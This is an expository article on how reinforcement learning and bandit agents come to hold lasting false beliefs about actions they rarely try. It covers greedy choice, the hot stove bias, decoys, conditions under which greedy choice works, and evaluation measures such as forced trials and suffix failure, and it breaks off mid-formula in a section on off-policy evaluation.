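# Exploration and False Beliefs About Untried Actions in Reinforcement Learning

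## How an agent comes to hold a false belief about an action

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It learns mostly about the actions it takes. If unlucky early results or its starting assumptions make it underestimate a good action, it may stop taking that action. It then gets no further evidence to correct the estimate, so the error can last as long as the agent runs.

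### The loop and its vocabulary

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore illustrate the interaction with a short exchange between an agent and its environment. The agent starts in state 65, where it has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives -4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but now receives 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because rewards and next states are generally random, with probabilities that the agent does not know.

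A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One line of a policy might be "in state 65, take action 2." The agent's problem is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action affects both the reward and the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The course notes in MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2024) give a small example of such a process. A robot can move left, collect a reward of 1 and return to its starting point, or it can move right and walk down a ten-step hallway with a reward of 1,000 at the end. The *action value* of moving right is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the policy is to keep going right. One trip down the hallway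 is then worth 1,000 × 0.9⁹, or about 387, at the starting point. Going left for ever is worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Moving right is worth far less if the policy is to turn back halfway.

The agent estimates the action's value because it does not have these numbers. This estimate is its *belief*, which it may hold as a single number, as a probability distribution, or implicitly in the weights of a neural network.

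If every action leaves the agent in the same state, the problem is a *bandit problem*, named after the slang term for a slot machine. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a room with several gambling machines and a fixed number of pulls. Each machine, or *arm*, pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, and earlier choices do not change those probabilities. *Regret* is the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. If the best arm pays with probability 0.7 and the agent spends 100 pulls on one that pays with probability 0.5, its expected regret from those pulls is 20.

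An agent may also keep explicit probabilities. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards. If the prior treats every payoff probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n pulls of an arm and w payoffs, the posterior expectation of the next payoff is (w + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 for an untried arm, 1/3 after a single failure and 2/3 after a single success. After 70 payoffs in 100 pulls, it is 71/102, or about 0.696, which is close to the observed rate of 0.7. The prior has almost no effect on the estimate by then, but it still has a large effect after only one pull.

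### Choosing actions means choosing data

In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, the learner trains on examples labeled with the right answers. Its errors don't affect which examples it sees next. A photo classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves will keep seeing correctly labeled huskies during training.

A reinforcement learning agent gets no such labels. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, it learns the reward and the next state that followed its action, but not which action would have been best. It also doesn't learn what rewards the other actions would have produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the agent's influence on its own future data among the reasons why reinforcement learning is often harder than supervised learning, and adds that the data change whenever the policy does. A policy based on a false belief therefore also determines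 whether the agent will gather the evidence against that belief.

*Exploration* means choosing an action for what the agent may learn from it, even though another action currently looks better. A *greedy agent* never explores, because it always takes the action with the highest current estimated value.

### A two-arm example

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher average reward so far, breaking ties at random. The first two trials have four possible outcomes.

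| First result from A | First result from B | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | Takes A for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Takes B for good |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Picks at random until an arm pays, then keeps that arm |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | May switch between the arms for a while, then settles on one |

If A returns 0 and B returns 1 at the start, their averages are 0 and 1, so the agent takes B. Because B has returned 1 once, its average can never fall to 0. Even if the next 99 pulls of B all failed, its average would be 0.01, still above A's, so the agent keeps taking B. In practice B's average drifts towards 0.5, and the agent's belief about B becomes very accurate. Its belief about A stays at 0, based on one pull, although the true value is 0.7.

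*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) uses the same observation in a proof. The greedy rule selects only the arm with the higher average, so the lower average does not change. The proof also shows that, with probability 1, a greedy agent with two arms eventually stops switching. The arm it settles on varies from run to run.

Each round spent on B instead of A costs 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Over 1,000 later rounds the unlucky start therefore adds

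0.15 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 30

to the expected regret. This is a floor, because two of the other starts can also end badly. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, work out these cases for any number of arms. When both first pulls fail, the first arm to pay is B with probability 0.5/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.42. That raises the chance of ending on B by 0.0625 and the expected loss by another 12.5. When both first pulls pay, the agent can again end on B, but the probability has no equally simple formula, and Zhou and colleagues bound it numerically.

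The figure of 30 is an average over all runs. The unlucky start happens in only 15 percent of them, but the agent then loses about 200. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a more lopsided case, in which the greedy agent misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01 and has no regret after the initial pulls with probability 0.81. A few test runs can easily miss such rare failures. Even at 15 percent, five independent runs will all avoid the unlucky start about 44 percent of the time.

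The loss also grows in proportion to the length of the run. The expected loss from the same start is 0.3 over ten rounds and 30,000 over a million. Zhou and colleagues argue from this that a greedy rule can be a reasonable choice when the run is short, which "Choosing an exploration rule for repeated choices" discusses. Over long runs a greedy rule does worse than the best bandit algorithms, whose regret on a given problem grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) note in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. They cite a start like this one, with a 0 from the best arm and a 1 from the other, as the classic example of a *learning failure*, a run in which the agent permanently stops choosing the best action or never chooses it.

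The agent can still wrongly settle on B if it first pulls each arm ten times instead of once. The probability that A returns only zeros falls to 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, but the agent also gets stuck whenever A's average is low enough for B's average to stay above it from then on. After ten pulls each, B is ahead in about 12 percent of runs. In some of those runs, B's average later dips below A's and the agent goes back to A, but in the rest it never does.

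An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) generalizes this argument. The agent never returns to the better arm if that arm's average ends the trial phase somewhat below the worse arm's true mean and the worse arm's average stays above that level from then on. The first condition is not rare when the trials are few. The probability that both hold is at least proportional to the gap between the two arms, and it does not shrink exponentially with the number of initial trials, although the all-zeros calculation would suggest that it does. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) finds the same scaling for decision makers who each pick the arm that looks best to them.

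When an agent overestimates an action's value, the error tends to correct itself, because the agent chooses the action and each disappointing reward lowers the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this effect corrective feedback. If the estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and doesn't receive the rewards that would raise it. The errors that remain are therefore biased toward underestimation, and the section "Judging whether a wrong estimate will correct itself" derives the size of this bias.

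### Three kinds of fault

The two-arm agent underestimated a good action because it had too little evidence, and that evidence was unlucky. An agent can also underestimate a good action when it has no evidence about it, or despite having plenty. The agent avoids the good action in all three cases, so they look alike from outside, but they need different fixes.

**The agent never tried the action.** Its estimate then comes entirely from the prior, or from whatever serves as a prior in its design. Suppose that, before any pulls, the agent expects 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B, and that the true values are again 0.7 and 0.5. It chooses B. As long as its estimate for B stays above 0.4, which is likely when B really gives a reward half the time, it has no reason to try A. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses this failure for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly after every pull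 and then acts greedily on them. Its belief about A stays false because it has no observations of A to update on.

An agent that plans a few steps ahead can still explore too little. Banihashem and colleagues study a sequence of decision makers who each control a few consecutive pulls, see everything their predecessors saw, and plan optimally for their own turn. Each has some reason to explore, because what they learn from the first pull can improve their choice on the next. Yet for any fixed turn length, there is a positive probability that the better arm gets no more than some bounded number of pulls in the whole history, even when it is better by a clear margin. The result assumes that each pull has a small cost and that a decision maker may skip a pull. Failure is not inevitable in every problem of this type. For example, if the two arms had fixed payoffs, and each decision maker had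 two pulls and kept only the better result, the first would try both arms and everyone after would know which to take.

**The agent tried the action too few times and had bad luck.** This happens in the two-arm example. In a more extreme case, from an MIT study question, an action pays off nine times in ten, but the first three attempts return nothing. The chance of that is one in a thousand, so an agent learning about a thousand such actions will encounter it once on average.

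Unlucky samples of one action can also give the agent a false belief about another if it assumes that their rewards are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) examines an agent that knows a set of possible reward patterns across the arms and acts on the one that fits its data best. A single unrepresentative sample from each of several arms can make a false pattern fit best. Suppose that the best arm under this pattern is not actually the best, but the pattern predicts that arm's own reward correctly. The agent then keeps pulling this arm, called a "decoy", and the rewards it collects remain consistent with its false belief about the other arms.

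**The agent has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.** This can happen to the robot in the hallway if it learns by Q-learning, a common method that sets an action's estimate to the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. All estimates start at 0. The robot walks the whole hallway once and collects 1,000. Only the estimate for the last step changes, because at every earlier step the reward was 0 and the estimate for the next state was still 0. Back at the start, moving right still has an estimate of 0, while a single move left raises that action's estimate to 1. It takes ten trips for the estimate for moving right from the start to reach 387. A greedy robot that had also tried going left would not make the second trip, even though it had already found the reward at the end of the hallway.

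More trips would correct the estimate in this small example, but they may not when the agent uses a neural network. Kumar and colleagues point out that when an agent computes its learning target from its own estimate of the next state, an error in that estimate passes into the target, and repeatedly observing the same transition does not remove it. In one experiment, they gave the learning algorithm every transition in a small decision problem, which ruled out missing data and unlucky samples as causes of error, and used a network large enough to represent the correct values. When they weighted the transitions by how often the current policy would visit them, the error fell quickly at first and then levelled off well above zero, and the learned policy stayed worse than the best one.

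## Judging whether a wrong estimate will correct itself

Whether an agent corrects an estimate of an action's value that is too low depends on the evidence it keeps collecting. If it still takes the action, but less often, it will correct the error slowly. If it has stopped taking the action, it can still correct the error when its other actions provide information about it. A designer can often work out which case applies before running the agent.

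### The hot stove effect

In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March coined the term *hot stove effect* for the bias that results when learners avoid whatever has gone badly. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears whenever a poor first impression leads to a smaller sample, even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. For example, an employer who has a bad first experience with one university's graduates may keep hiring them, but in smaller numbers.

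In his main example, an action's rewards follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. Its final estimate is the plain average of all the samples.

The first average is positive half the time, and its mean in those cases is 0.564. The first two samples then make up 2/12 of the final average and the later ones average 0, which leaves 0.094. When the first average is negative, its mean is −0.564. The first two samples now make up 2/3 of the final average, which leaves −0.376. The expected final average is therefore

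(0.094 − 0.376) / 2 = −0.141.

The bias arises because later samples dilute early good luck more than early bad luck, even though every sample is unbiased and the learner weights them all equally. Denrell reports that 58.7 percent of the final averages fall below the true value. An exact calculation gives 58.5 percent for any standard deviation.

For k first samples, h further samples if the first average exceeds a threshold c, and l further samples if it does not, Denrell's formula for the bias is

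−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the true mean is 0. The bias grows with the noise: at σ = 5 it is −0.705. Setting l to 0 gives the case of a learner that gives up on the action after a bad start. The bias is then −0.235 with ten further samples after a good start, and it approaches −0.282 as that number grows. More time does not help this learner, because half of all runs end with the first two samples. If the learner keeps taking even a few samples of an action it dislikes, the bias disappears in the long run. An agent's sampling rate for an unpopular action therefore matters most when it reaches zero.

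Denrell proves that for any reward distribution, not just the normal distribution, the expected average is too low if the second sample gets larger as the first average rises, and too high if it gets smaller. An engineer who reruns only the disappointing configurations of a system will therefore end up with averages that are too high. Both results also hold for a learner that gives recent rewards more weight, provided its initial belief is correct.

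Unlike a plain average, a Bayesian estimate takes account of the number of samples behind it. Denrell finds that this removes the bias only from the average belief. Suppose each learner faces a different action, the true means come from a normal prior with mean 0, and the learners know this prior. The average belief over all learners then stays at exactly 0, however they choose their sample sizes, because a learner that expected to lower its estimate later would already have lowered it. Yet under the same sampling rule, 53.4 percent of the learners finish with a belief below 0, and with noisier rewards the share rises to 57.7 percent.

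These results are compatible because the distribution of beliefs is skewed. Most learners with a negative belief have taken only three samples, so their beliefs stay close to the prior mean, while most learners with a positive belief have taken twelve, so their beliefs can move further from it. "Below 0" means below the prior mean, not below the true value of the learner's action. Some of these learners correctly believe that their action is poor.

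Being correct on average does not make an individual learner retry an action it has abandoned. The result also requires the prior to match the real frequencies of good and bad actions (discussed in "Choosing a prior that allows correction").

### Self-identifiability and decoys

Denrell's results give the direction and size of the expected error, but they don't show whether a greedy agent can get stuck for good in a particular problem. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo answer that question for bandit problems with finitely many arms and finitely many possible reward functions. A *reward function* lists the average reward of every arm. The agent knows the set of possible functions, which includes the true one, f\*. As before, it acts on the function that best fits its data, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error.

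A suboptimal arm is *self-identifiable* if learning its exact average reward alone would be enough to show that it is not the best arm. Formally, arm a is self-identifiable if it is suboptimal under every function f in the set for which f(a) = f\*(a). The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm is.

A *decoy* is a false reward function that is correct about its own favorite arm. If that arm is d and the truly best arm is a\*, then

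f_decoy(d) = f\*(d) < f\*(a\*).

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when its set of functions contains no decoy.

The two arms from the earlier example, with true averages of 0.7 and 0.5, illustrate both cases. In each half of the table, the agent considers only the two functions shown.

| What the agent knows | Reward function | Arm A | Arm B | Best arm | Is it a decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
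| B's average is 0.5 | True | 0.7 | 0.5 | A | |
| | False | 0.3 | 0.5 | B | Yes, it is correct about B |
| The averages add up to 1.2 | True | 0.7 | 0.5 | A | |
| | False | 0.5 | 0.7 | B | No, it is wrong about B |

Suppose the first pull of A returns 0 and the first pull of B returns 1. In both halves of the table, the false function's squared error is then 0.40 smaller than the true function's, so the agent pulls B.

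If the agent knows that the averages add up to 1.2, the false function predicts 0.7 for B. Each further pull of B then adds, on average, 0.2² = 0.04 more to the false function's error than to the true function's. Ten pulls with typical results cancel the difference of 0.40, and soon afterwards the agent returns to A, having corrected its belief about A without pulling it.

With the decoy, both functions predict 0.5 for B. Each further pull of B adds the same amount to both errors, so the difference of 0.40 never changes and the agent never returns to A. The agent can also get stuck on B after a good start, if A later has a run of failures. The total probability that the agent ends up on B for good is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

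Slivkins and colleagues prove that the same division holds in general. Let K be the number of arms, and let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between a given function and any other function in the set.

- **Without a decoy,** the greedy agent's expected regret after t rounds is at most the length of its initial trial phase plus (K/Γ)² times a constant times log t, with Γ measured from the true function. This holds for any initial data.
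- **With a decoy,** an agent that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive probability of pulling the decoy's favorite arm in every later round. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time. The probability is at least e^(−cK/Γ²) for some constant c, with Γ measured from the decoy.

The proof for problems without a decoy generalizes the ten-pull calculation. Suppose the agent keeps pulling an inferior arm, so its observed average settles near its true value. Any function that ranks this arm first must mispredict its value by at least Γ. That function's total error grows with every pull, while the observed averages stay close to the true function's predictions. After roughly K/Γ² pulls, ignoring logarithmic factors, no function that ranks the arm first can fit the data best, and the agent does not choose the arm again.

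To prove that a decoy can trap the agent, Slivkins and colleagues combine two chance events. In the first, the initial samples of every arm except the one that is best under the decoy fall close to the decoy's predictions. In the second, the sample average of that remaining arm stays close to its true value from then on. As long as both hold, the decoy fits the data best. The events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur.

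### How common decoys are

Knowing that the arms' rewards follow some pattern does not reliably protect a greedy agent. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of several standard patterns. One is a linear pattern, in which each feature of an arm adds to or subtracts from the reward. Suppose a web page has two design choices, each coded +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best page is (+1, +1), with a reward of 0.8, while (+1, −1) has a reward of 0.4. Under the false weights 0.2 and −0.2, (+1, −1) also has a reward of 0.4 but is the best page. A greedy agent that settles on it gets the reward it expects, so it has no reason to switch.

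Smoothness does not help much either. If the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards, almost any action could be a local maximum. Everything the agent observes at its current action is consistent with a reward function that has the correct value there and lower values all around it.

Slivkins and colleagues extend the definition to multi-step reinforcement learning, for an agent that acts on the most likely model of its environment. A decoy is a false model in which an inferior policy is the best one, and which predicts the same distribution of rewards and observations under that policy as the true model. For the hallway robot that always goes left for a reward of 1, a world with nothing at the end of the hallway is a decoy, because it would look the same to the robot and going left would be the best policy there. A camera that showed the end of the hallway from the starting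 point would remove this decoy, because the two worlds would produce different observations.

A designer can check without running a simulation whether a wrong estimate will correct itself. The designer takes a policy the agent might settle on and looks for another world the agent considers possible, in which that policy would produce the same data and be optimal. If such a world exists, the agent needs some reason to explore.

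### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies the problems in which permanent failure is possible, but it does not usefully estimate how often failure happens. In the decoy example from the table, K/Γ² is 2/0.4² = 12.5. Even with c = 1, a bound of this form would be about four in a million, while the actual probability is 43 percent. With ten arms and a Γ of 0.1, the bound would be e^(−1000). Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability could be very small and that finding good constants for an arbitrary set of functions appears difficult. "Choosing an exploration rule for repeated choices" gives sharper failure rates for greedy and nearly greedy agents.

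The amount of initial data also matters. The proof of failure uses exactly one sample per arm, and an agent with more samples may do much better. In the same example, taking ten initial samples of A instead of one reduces the probability of ending on B from 43 percent to about 11 percent.

An agent that is certain to recover may still take too long to be useful. With ten arms and a Γ of 0.01, for example, the factor (K/Γ)² is a million. If the set of functions is infinite, Γ can be zero, so Slivkins and colleagues add a safety margin to their conditions. They prove that the agent succeeds if even an approximate value of each inferior arm would rule it out as the best arm, and that it fails if there is a decoy far enough from the edge of the set. Cases in between remain open. All of these results assume that the true function is in the set. "When evidence arrives and the belief stays wrong"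 covers agents for which it is not.

Slivkins and colleagues also show that in a problem without decoys, any algorithm has sublinear regret as long as it stops pulling arms that the data have already identified as inferior, so greedy choice deserves little credit for succeeding there. An agent may therefore do well in a test environment only because that environment has no decoys, and the same agent can fail in one that has them.

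### Agents that plan a few steps ahead

Decision makers can also stop using the better arm when each one plans several consecutive pulls, as in the study by Banihashem and colleagues. Their proof gives a criterion for when this happens. A decision maker with m pulls will not start with an arm that looks worse now and would still look worse after m − 1 successes in a row.

Suppose arm B has a stable estimate of 0.6, and arm A started with a uniform prior and has failed twice, so its estimate is 1/4. With two pulls per turn, a success on the first pull would raise A's estimate only to 2/5, which is still below 0.6, so the agent doesn't try A. With five pulls per turn, successes on the first four would raise it to 5/8, so the criterion no longer rules A out.

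Longer turns therefore make it harder for an arm to drop out. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of failure that shrinks exponentially with the length of the turn, but how the actual probability changes is an open question. Failure is also not assured when decision makers must pull an arm every time. If they care only about their best result, they have no reason to prefer either arm after one success. If they then choose at random, they explore by accident, and the group eventually learns which arm is better.

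### Varied situations can replace exploration

In many applications the agent sees a description of the situation, called the *context*, before each choice. A clinic, for example, sees a patient's records before choosing a treatment. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that variation among contexts can make a greedy agent try every arm.

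Suppose the context is a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the average reward of each of two arms, A and B, is x times that arm's unknown coefficient. If the agent's estimate of A's coefficient is higher than its estimate of B's, A looks better when x is positive and B looks better when x is negative. Whatever the two estimates are, the agent pulls each arm about half the time, so it corrects both estimates.

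Bastani and colleagues call the general condition *covariate diversity*. For a context vector X, it requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

Here u is the difference between the two arms' estimated coefficients, and the indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} selects the contexts in which the agent prefers one of them. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much those contexts vary along their least varied direction. The condition thus ensures that each arm receives enough data, with enough variation, whatever the agent currently believes. With two arms, linear rewards and some standard technical assumptions, the greedy agent's regret then grows only logarithmically with time, which is the best possible rate.

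The condition fails if each arm has a baseline reward that does not depend on the context. The agent may then underestimate an arm's baseline so badly that the arm looks worse in every context, and the agent never tries it again. The condition therefore excludes many realistic problems, since one treatment may be better than another for nearly everyone.

The guarantee can also fail with a third arm. In the example with a single number x, suppose the estimated coefficients of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0. A looks best for every positive x and B for every negative x, so the agent never pulls C, even if C's true coefficient is 2. With more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy agent succeeds with some probability, and their lower bound on that probability falls as the number of arms or the noise increases.

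Slivkins and colleagues obtain a guarantee for any number of arms in a different linear model, where each arm has its own description and all arms share one set of coefficients. If the descriptions vary independently and in every direction, any policy's rewards eventually reveal the shared coefficients, so there are no decoys. But if one arm has a feature that the others lack, the other arms' rewards reveal nothing about that feature's weight, and a decoy may exist. Decoys are again common, even when the contexts vary widely, if there is no linear or similar formula that carries information between distant contexts.

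The practical evidence is mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* expresses doubt that many practical problems meet the diversity condition. The comparison shows that greedy choice often works, though a designer still has to check whether an arm can look bad in every context.

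### Many good arms make individual errors harmless

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of rounds, such as a recommendation system with thousands of products. It assumes that the arms' average rewards come from a distribution with plenty of values near the top. A greedy agent that tries each arm once will abandon many good arms after an unlucky start, but it needs to keep only one of them.

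Bayati and colleagues show that when rewards are 0 or 1, an arm whose true average is at least 0.9 has at least a 20 percent chance that its observed average always stays above 0.8. A single such arm therefore has up to an 80 percent chance that its observed average falls to 0.8 or below at some point. With 20 such arms, the chance that this happens to all of them is at most about 1 percent.

With T rounds and about √T arms, the greedy agent's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. If there are more arms, the agent can match this rate by picking about √T of them at random and ignoring the rest. The proven rates are worse for other kinds of reward, although the greedy agent still did well in simulations.

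Here the agent never learns that the arms it abandoned were good, and many of its beliefs stay false. It still earns close to the maximum reward because it has found another arm that is almost as good. Someone who needs accurate estimates of every arm, for instance to decide which products to discontinue, cannot rely on this result.

The number of near-best arms is therefore what matters. In a simulation with contexts from a letter-recognition dataset, Bayati and colleagues found that the greedy agent did much worse with 8 arms than with 300. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* proves a bound without assuming a distribution over arms. It includes a term

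T × e^(−Nε²/2),

where N is the number of arms within ε of the best. For ε = 0.1, about 600 such arms are needed to bring this term below 5 percent of T. A problem with one outstanding action and hundreds of mediocre ones gets no protection from either result.

### Exploring only when the data call for it

Exploration has drawbacks that a regret calculation may leave out. Bastani and colleagues point out that giving a patient a treatment that currently looks worse may be unethical, and that showing a customer an unsuitable advertisement may lose the customer permanently. Slivkins and colleagues add that the person who bears the risk is usually not the one who benefits, since the information mainly helps later users. Exploration also makes a system harder to design. A platform whose users make their own choices can't force them to try an unfamiliar product.

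To limit these downsides, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It acts greedily for an initial period, then starts checking whether each arm's data vary enough in every direction. If the smallest eigenvalue for any arm falls below λ₀t/4 at round t, it switches to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret grows logarithmically even when covariate diversity does not hold.

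In simulations with two arms and 10,000 rounds, Greedy-First never switched to exploring in 1,000 runs when the contexts met the diversity condition. When Bastani and colleagues added a baseline reward to each arm, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another. A purely greedy agent did very badly on average in those two settings, although it succeeded in a significant fraction of the runs. Greedy-First had the lowest regret of the algorithms tested there because it explored only in the runs that seemed to need it.

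The switch can happen even when the agent has not underestimated an arm, because an arm that is worse in every context should receive few pulls under any good algorithm. After a switch, the operator can either test the arm on randomly chosen cases or drop it and continue greedily.

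## Finding a false belief in an existing agent

To find out whether an agent underestimates an action, an evaluator has to find the gaps in the agent's records and then fill them:

1. List every action the agent could take, and count how often it took each one in each kind of situation.
2. For the actions with low counts, write down the value the agent predicts.
3. Where it is safe, force the agent to take those actions in a random sample of situations, and compare the rewards with the predictions.
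4. Repeat the training with many random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), and look at each run separately.

### Counts and forced trials

The list of actions should come from the environment's specification, since a list drawn from the agent's records omits any action the agent never tried. The counts of how often the agent took each action also need splitting by situation, because an agent that gives a treatment to 10 percent of all patients may never give it to patients over 70.

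Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, summarize such counts as *action coverage*. If N_t(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a up to round t, then

C_t = (number of actions with N_t(a) > 0) / (number of available actions).

Low coverage shows that the agent has never tried some actions, but high coverage is little evidence that its beliefs are correct, because one trial counts as much as a thousand. The greedy agent with two arms reaches a coverage of 1 after two pulls, even in the runs where it then abandons the better arm.

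In a forced trial, the evaluator overrides one choice and then lets the agent's policy continue, as the definition of action value requires. The agent should not learn from these trials until the comparison is complete, or its belief will change during the measurement. The evaluator should also fix the number of trials in advance. Stopping after poor early results would reproduce the bias that Denrell found in learners.

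For a reward of 0 or 1, the average of n trials has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.1 for 25 trials and 0.05 for 100. Suppose the agent predicts 0.3 for an action and 100 forced trials average 0.5. The difference is four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. An evaluator who tests many actions will still see some false alarms, because about five of every 100 correct predictions will miss by more than two standard errors. Running a new batch of trials for those actions will usually show which predictions are wrong.

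Measuring the agent's preferred action in the same situations also helps, because an underestimate reduces reward only if it changes the agent's choice. This comparison works even for an agent that stores no explicit values.

In long tasks, forcing one action may not be enough to reveal a false belief. If the hallway robot's policy is to turn back, it will do so after a single forced step to the right and get no reward, so its low estimate for that step is correct under that policy. The evaluator finds the reward of 1,000 only by forcing the whole walk.

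### Why one run is not enough

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to design learning algorithms, gives an example from MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. Each run either solved the task with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. Eight of ten runs succeeded, and the mean was −144.9, which is typical of neither group. An earlier set of three runs had two failures and a mean of −178.6. If one run in five fails, a set of three will have at least two failures about 10 percent of the time.

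A narrow confidence interval from a few runs can also be misleading. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the 95 percent interval averaged about 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, however, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which the results of the next 17 runs contradicted.

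Some summaries remove the failures altogether. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to outliers, but here the evaluator is looking for the outliers. In the MountainCar example, it would discard both failed runs and report about −130. When failures are more common, it averages failures with successes. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a task on which 40 percent of training runs scored about 0.09 and 60 percent about 0.80, giving an interquartile mean of 0.56.

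The evaluator should plot every run and count the failures. If ten runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 runs without a failure.

### Measures of failure in bandit problems

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use two measures that detect trouble in fairly short runs. *Greedy frequency* is the share of rounds in which the agent took an arm with the highest average reward so far:

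G_t = (1/t) × (number of rounds up to t with a greedy choice).

A *suffix failure* at round t means that the agent never takes the best arm from round t to the last round, T:

F_t = 1 if a_i ≠ a\* for every round i from t to T, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging F_t over runs gives the suffix failure frequency. With five arms, a gap of 0.2 and 100 rounds, the greedy algorithm had a suffix failure at round 50 in 48 percent of 1,000 runs. The figure was 2 percent for UCB, which adds a bonus to its estimates of arms it has rarely tried.

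Average reward may not show this difference. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compared the same two algorithms on five arms with normally distributed rewards.

| | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward over 50 rounds | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Average reward over 300 rounds | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Greedy frequency over 300 rounds | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Suffix failures at round 50 | 25.0% | 3.1% |

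Greedy frequency hardly separates failing agents from successful ones, because a successful agent also becomes greedy once it has found the best arm. It also depends on the agent's history. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran UCB on 30-round histories, and it made the greedy choice in 84 percent of those gathered by random pulls but only 55 percent of those gathered by Thompson sampling, another exploring algorithm. Two agents' greedy frequencies are therefore comparable only when measured on the same histories.

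To test for suffix failure, the evaluator must know which arm is best, which usually requires a simulator or many forced trials. A finite run also cannot prove that the agent would never have returned to that arm, and a short window produces false alarms. An agent that picks among five arms at random will miss the best one for ten rounds in a row about 11 percent of the time. Over 50 rounds it will almost never do so, and it then passes the test without having learned anything. To catch such agents, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also track the share of rounds spent on the least-used arm, multiplied by the number of arms. The result is 1 when the agent uses all arms equally and should fall as it drops poor arms.

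Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, split an agent's loss by cause. In their simulation, an agent has 60 noisy measurements with which to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates. Let q(a) be a candidate's true value, M the set of candidates the agent measured, and â its final choice. Then

exploration loss = max q(a) over all candidates − max q(a) over M,

selection loss = max q(a) over M − q(â).

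The losses from exploration and selection add up to the total shortfall. The best candidate was worth 8.762, and one scripted strategy, which tries small changes to its best candidate so far, lost 0.67 through exploration and 0.23 through selection.

An agent has exploration loss when it never tried the good options, and selection loss when it tried one but misjudged it. Neither loss shows how to fix the problem. A two-arm agent that has pulled A once and is stuck on B has an exploration loss of zero and a selection loss of 0.2, even though it needed more pulls of A. Calculating either loss also requires the options' true values. If the evaluator uses noisy averages instead, the highest one will probably be inflated by luck, which distorts both losses.

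### Using another policy's records

If forced trials are too costly, the evaluator may be able to use existing records. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy, the target, from data that another policy, the logger, collected. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyze the basic method, inverse propensity weighting. For N records of a situation X_i, an action A_i and a reward R_i, the estimate is

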